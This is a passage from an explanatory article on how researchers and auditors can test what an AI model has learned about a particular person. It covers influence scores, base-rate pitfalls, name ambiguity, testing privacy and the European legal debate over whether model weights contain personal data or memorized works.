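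Researchers also disagree about how to interpret influence scores. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which is rarely the case for neural networks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, therefore treats influence as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of what would happen if the model were retrained without that sentence.

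### Contribution is not knowledge

Even perfect estimates of influence would not always show what a model has learned about someone. Suppose a model has trained on 200 pictures by a painter and 5,000 by imitators, all captioned with the painter's name. Its attempts at the style score 0.80 for similarity to the painter's work. They would score 0.78 if the model had trained without the originals, and 0.30 if it had trained without either set. The originals therefore have an influence of only 0.02, although the model has learned the style well.

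The 0.02 and 0.50 figures are both correct, but they measure different things. The painter's own pictures contributed 0.02 when the imitations were also present. Removing everything about the painter, including imitations that carry the painter's name, gives 0.50, which is the figure that fits the definition of person-specific knowledge. Adding up the individual influences of the 5,200 pictures could still miss most of that 0.50, because every picture has thousands of substitutes.

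A Shapley value instead divides credit for the overlap between the painter and the imitators. If the originals alone would give a score of 0.70, the painter gets credit for 0.21 and the imitators for 0.29. That may be a fairer basis for payment, but the 0.21 doesn't measure how well the model has learned the style either.

Influence can also be high when the model has learned nothing about the person. A woman's sharp, well-lit photographs may help a model draw faces in general, and so rank high for a portrait of somebody else. Some images will also rank highest for any prompt, even one containing an invented name. A tester should therefore run the same search for matched control names and check whether her photographs rank higher for her own name than for the others. Liu and colleagues warn that attribution scores alone don't establish copying or a right to compensation.

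All of these methods need the training data, and nearly all also need the model's weights. An AI company, or an auditor with the same access, could use them to investigate a complaint, but the person who complained usually couldn't.

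## Checking what a model knows about anyone

Most tests so far have used artists, celebrities or invented people. Artists and celebrities are convenient because their work, photographs and biographies are public, and a large model has probably learned something about them. To test an ordinary person, the tester has to get the reference material from that person, and a larger share of the model's right answers will be guesses. The model has probably learned little or nothing about most ordinary people, so false alarms can easily outnumber real findings.

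### What each test requires

All the tests in the table require a way to query or examine the model. The middle column lists what else the tester needs.

| Test | What else the tester needs | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Style or voice | Samples of the person's work, and work by similar artists or writers | The person for their own work, an auditor for the rest |
| Matching photographs to a name | Several photographs and a long list of other names | The person for the photographs, an auditor for the list |
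| Comparing generated portraits | The name, altered names, and photographs of other people to calibrate the likeness score | An auditor |
| Facts attached to a name | True facts, matched control names and, for WikiMem, the probability of any sentence | The person for the facts, an auditor for the names, the developer for the probabilities if the model is closed |
| Probes of internal activity | The weights, and labeled examples about the person and similar people | The developer, or an auditor if the weights are public |
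| Unlearning | The weights, a forget set, and questions about similar and unrelated people | The developer, or an auditor if the weights are public |
| Influence functions | The weights and the training data | The developer, or an auditor with the same access |
| Direct comparison | A counterfactual model trained without the person's data | The developer |

Neither the person nor the developer can run every test alone, because the person has the facts and photographs while the developer usually has the weights and training data. If a developer publishes a model's weights, an auditor can use probes and unlearning, but tracing an answer to its source also requires the training data, which few developers publish.

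A fact test is the most practical choice for most people, because they have a birthplace, a job and an address to check. Few have published enough writing or art for a style test, and the tests of generated faces did little better than chance for the least famous people.

### When the model knows few of the people tested

Suppose a test flags 80% of the people a model has learned about and 20% of the people it hasn't. If *p* is the share of people it has learned about, the chance that a flag is right is

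$$\Pr(\text{learned}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-p)}$$

If half of the people tested are people the model has learned about, 80% of the flags are right. If only one in a hundred are, a test of 10,000 people will flag 80 of the 100 the model has learned about and 1,980 of the other 9,900. Only 80 of the 2,060 flags, or about 4%, are right.

Researchers often validate their tests on groups of equal size. Alper and colleagues paired every real name with an altered one, and Staufer and Morehouse compared 100 famous people with 100 invented ones. The AUC doesn't reveal problems caused by unequal group sizes either, because it doesn't depend on how many people are in each group.

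For ordinary people, a low false-alarm rate matters more than catching everybody. Webster and Furon's photograph test identified 25–36% of the people in the training data when set to wrongly flag 0.25% of the others. If it caught 30%, and the model had learned about one person in a hundred, about 55% of its flags would be right. The test would miss most of the people the model had learned about, but its flags would be right more often than if it were set to catch more people.

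Repeating the 80% test also helps if the results are independent. Each flag multiplies the odds by four (0.8 divided by 0.2), so four flags in a row would raise the probability from 1% to 72%. But results from different wordings of the same question are not independent. If the model guesses from a surname that a man speaks Polish, it will probably make the same guess in every wording.

A single fact that is hard to guess is more useful. Suppose a model can give the full birth date of half the people it has learned about, while a blind guess is right once in 35,000 tries. One correct date multiplies the odds that the model has learned about the person by 17,500, raising the probability from 1% to over 99%. Even if the model could infer the decade of birth from the first name, leaving about 3,650 possible dates, the probability would still be about 95%.

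This works only if the test itself doesn't make the fact easier to guess. About 45 of the participants in Staufer and Morehouse's study tested their date of birth, and GPT-4o got two of those dates right. But LMP2 had sent GPT-4o the first two characters of each true date, and the model often answered with only the first part of a date. The two correct answers may have contained little more than the digits the participants had supplied.

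### Why finding nothing proves less

One correct answer that the model couldn't have guessed shows that it has learned something about a person. A tester would have to check every fact about the person, using every form of their name and every prompt, to show that the model has learned nothing.

Suppose a tester runs 300 independent trials and the model never produces the person's address. If *r* is the chance that it produces the address in any one trial, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − *r*)<sup>300</sup>. This falls below 5% once *r* is above about 1%, so the tester can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than that. More generally, the upper limit on the rate after *n* trials with no successes is about 3/*n*. To lower it to one in 10,000, the tester would need 30,000 trials.

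The limit applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. Three hundred questions about a person's address don't show what the model knows about their medical condition, or what it would produce if a prompt also named their employer. The trials also have to be independent. Many testers set a model to always give its most likely answer, and repeating one prompt 300 times at that setting counts as only one trial.

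The meaning of a negative result also depends on how likely it was beforehand that the model had learned about the person. For an ordinary person, a negative result on the 80% test lowers that probability from 1% to 0.25%. The probability was already low, and the test still misses 20 of every 100 people the model has learned about. For a celebrity, a negative result only lowers the probability from 99% to 96%.

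Software can also report a weak association as no association. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports that LMP2 shows a message about "no meaningful associations" when its confidence score is below 15%. The score measures how strongly the model's answers agree, so LMP2 could show that message even if a correct address came up in a tenth of the answers. Staufer and colleagues point out that LMP2 also works only in English and the Latin alphabet, so it might miss facts that a model learned from Greek or Ukrainian pages and gives only when the name is in that script. The unlearning tests also showed that a model can stop giving an answer and still contain the information.

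### Shared and unusual names

A test based on a name depends on the name belonging to only one person. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) describes an American libel case in which an AI system attributed the acts of a convicted terrorist to Jeffrey Battle, a technology expert with the same name.

A namesake can lead a tester to underestimate or overestimate what a model knows about a person. If the model describes the namesake, the tester may mark its answers wrong and conclude that it has learned nothing about the intended person. If the two people are similar, for example both German engineers, the tester may count facts about the namesake as knowledge of the intended person.

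Adding a detail such as "from Stuttgart" helps to identify the right person, but it also gives the model something to guess from. Staufer and colleagues warn that extra context can lead a model to rely on stereotypes. The control names therefore need the same detail, so that guesses based on Stuttgart raise their scores too.

Language models can also fail to recognize unusual names. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of something else, such as a place, a company or a mineral. When they asked 12 language models to find people's names in short texts, the models found 20–40% fewer of these than of more recognizable names. For example, a model might mistake the rare Brazilian name Albanir for the country Albania. A developer who used a language model to find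 everything about a person in the training data could miss much of it if the person had such a name. In a fact test, the control names should be about as unusual as the real one.

### Refusals, web search and saved chats

Chatbots may decline to discuss private individuals, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model has learned anything about them. A tester can check whether the chatbot also declines to discuss matched control names. If it declines for all of them, the refusal is probably a general policy. If it declines only for the real name, the model may recognize the name or the developer may have blocked it, and the tester can't tell which from the outputs alone.

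Staufer and Morehouse tested GPT-4o through its API, the interface for software developers, which they say has fewer safety filters than the public chatbot. They suggest their results may therefore be an upper limit on what people would see in daily use. But they gave the model only a first name and surname, and they expect it to produce more from a more detailed prompt. The API, if available, is the better way to test what the model has learned, but someone worried about what strangers will read has reason to test the chatbot too.

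Chatbots can also look up a person on the web or use notes saved from earlier conversations, so they may answer correctly even if the model learned nothing about the person in training. To exclude these sources, the tester should turn off search and other tools and use a new account. Deleting saved notes doesn't change the model's weights, so it won't remove anything the model learned in training.

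Developers keep changing their systems, so a result applies only to the version tested. Staufer and colleagues recommend recording the prompts, the model version, the time and the number of queries. A data protection lawyer whom Staufer and Morehouse consulted wanted similar records for erasure requests, along with a measure of how stable the answers were. The lawyer also suggested repeating the prompts in the ordinary chatbot. Stable answers show that the model makes a claim regularly, but they don't show where the claim came from.

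### The privacy cost of a test

A person may have to send a company her name and part of her address to find out whether its model has learned the address. LMP2 keeps the full answer in the user's browser, but the model's provider receives the name and the first two characters of the answer, and could sometimes tell the true pair from the random ones. Staufer and Morehouse acknowledge that their method doesn't try to protect people from the provider. This privacy risk may be one reason so few participants tested their phone number or a medical condition.

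A tester could send the same fixed list of possible answers for everyone and mark the results on the person's own computer. The provider would then learn only the name and the topic. The same is true of open questions. With an open-weight model, the person can run the whole test on their own computer, but only for that model. For faces, a tester can compare portraits generated by the model, which avoids uploading a photograph.

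### Whether a model contains personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see the personal data an organization holds about them, to have errors corrected and, in some cases, to have the data erased. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Regulators disagree about whether a model's weights can contain such data. If weights can't contain it, these rights don't apply to them.

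In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024), Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI, concluded that people can demand access, correction or erasure for what goes into and comes out of an AI system, but not for the language model itself. It explained that a model splits the name Mia Müller into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model then learns how likely "ller" is to follow "Mü", which is a fact about German rather than about a woman called Mia Müller. The authority also argued that reproducing training text typically takes a targeted attack, and that confirming the result requires the training data. That could be more effort than the law expects anyone to make to identify a person. Developers must still follow the GDPR when they train a model.

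The argument about fragments is weak. The letters in a personnel file also carry no information about anyone until they are in the right order, and a model can learn to reproduce that order, as the Hubble models did with biographies of invented people. But the authority correctly noted that a plausible output can match the training data by coincidence, which is the problem that control names address.

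The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different view in December 2024. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it concluded that regulators have to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Information can relate to a person, it reasoned, even when its encoding hides the connection. For a model to be anonymous, two likelihoods must be "insignificant" for every person whose data helped to train it:

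- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from the model
- the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, whether or not they meant to

Regulators should consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, including direct access to the model. A public model may therefore need more testing than one that only a company's employees can access. The board also named models that can't count as anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to mimic it. The same reasoning seems to apply to an image adapter trained on one person's face.

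A developer can't meet this standard by testing a sample of people. Even if tests on 300 randomly chosen people reveal nothing, the model could still disclose data about up to 1% of the people in its training data, which would be 100,000 people out of ten million. The developer would also need evidence about how it selected and cleaned the data and how well the model resists attacks.

The board's standard also doesn't settle an individual's claim. A model that can recite the life of one living celebrity isn't anonymous, but a nurse in Stuttgart would still need evidence that it has learned something about her.

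### Arguments since the opinion

Lölfing, a data protection lawyer, counted 16 uses of "case by case" in the EDPB's opinion and predicted in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that national regulators would probably diverge. Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI, then asked for views in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025). *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) summarized the replies for the authority. Some respondents wanted to weigh the risk in each case, while one public body considered a language model an abstract mathematical object that is always anonymous.

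In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, the legal scholar Pesch (2025) disputes that extraction is especially difficult. Pesch argues that a chatbot user can obtain training data with a prompt as simple as "Who is…", and that developers who claim the risk is low should have to support that claim with research. In *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) also treat models as personal data, because models store facts and some of those facts are about people. The evidence that models store facts about people is strong for famous people and much weaker for everyone else. But developers have the access needed for the strongest tests, which supports Pesch's view that they should have to provide the evidence.

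The law firm VISCHER takes a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data*. It treats the prompt as the means of identifying a person, so whether a model contains personal data depends on how likely people are to use such a prompt in a given application. The answer could therefore differ between a customer service tool and a public chatbot that use the same model.

Hamburg's authority may no longer hold its original view. According to Pesch, two independent sources reported that the authority explicitly gave it up at a court hearing in Cologne in 2025. In that case, the consumer organization Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the court to stop Meta from training AI on consumers' Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025. Moos (2025), in *Update Datenschutz*, explains that the court made only a preliminary assessment and found no breach of the GDPR in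 training on adults' public posts. Pesch criticizes the court for relying on unsupported claims about the risks. Hamburg's commissioner expected the dispute to reach the EU's highest court, according to Computer Weekly's *Meta AI training will be challenged at Europe’s highest court*.

PPC Land reports that the European Commission circulated draft GDPR amendments in November 2025 that could make it easier for companies to justify using personal data for AI. But a decision that a company may train on someone's posts doesn't show what the model learned from them, or whether the person can have a particular fact removed.

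### Correcting a guess and erasing a fact

The right remedy depends partly on where an answer came from. If a model guessed a woman's native language from her name, there is no record of her to erase, but the company can still block or correct the answer. If the model learned her address from a web page, blocking the answer leaves the address in the weights.

BVDW (2025), a German digital industry association, argues that companies should always block outputs, because a model contains no personal records that anyone could edit, and compares this to how EU law treats search engines. Blocking is quick and may be enough for a chatbot that one company controls, but it is much less useful when the weights are public, because anybody can run the model without the filter. Pesch thinks removing data from a model is usually possible but costly. Removal may also make the remaining people's data easier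 to extract, Pesch warns, so a filter may be adequate in some cases.

False claims and guesses may still be covered by the law. The EDPB's opinion mentions inaccurate personal data that a model produces by statistical inference. Binns, for example, found a website that quoted him as a Cambridge professor discussing robots and emotion. He works at Oxford and had never heard of the website. Binns and Edwards assume, without proof, that a language model wrote the quotation. They think rights to correction and erasure may protect people better than libel law, though it isn't yet clear how far developers can comply.

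Staufer and Morehouse propose treating a claim about a named person as personal data if the model makes it consistently, whether or not it is true. They would exclude guesses that vary from one query to the next. People could test this from outside the model. But a model that answers "Polish" for every Polish surname is also consistent, so the rule would cover many stereotypes. That may be reasonable if the aim is to prevent harm, but a consistent answer wouldn't show that the model had learned anything about the person that could be erased.

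### Artists' claims

Copyright generally protects particular works, not the style they share, so an artist who shows that a model can imitate her brushwork has usually not shown copyright infringement. She needs evidence that the company copied her works, whether in training the model, in the model itself or in its output. If her claim is about the model itself, evidence that it memorized her works matters more than evidence that it can imitate her style.

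The Munich court LG München I accepted such evidence on 11 November 2025, in a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the court compared the original texts with the model's outputs from simple prompts. It concluded that the model had memorized the texts and that memorizing them in its parameters counted as reproduction. The court also held OpenAI, as the operator, responsible for the outputs because users had not provoked them with elaborate prompts. The case went on to Munich's higher regional court.

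The court could rely on a direct comparison because a model is very unlikely to guess a long passage of someone's text word for word. The same comparison would prove much less about a birthplace or native language, which is easier to guess, so a tester needs control names. The judgment concerns copyright, so it doesn't decide whether a model contains personal data, but it weakens the argument that training leaves only general patterns of language in a model.

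Unlike a copyright claim, a data protection claim does not require that anyone copied a work. A single fact about a living person can be personal data, however it is worded. A living painter might use copyright against a copied painting and the GDPR against a false claim about her life, but neither would usually stop a model from painting new pictures in her style. A style test could still support a claim that a company had trained on her work without permission, but the tester would have to rule out that the model had learned the style from imitators whose pictures carried her name.
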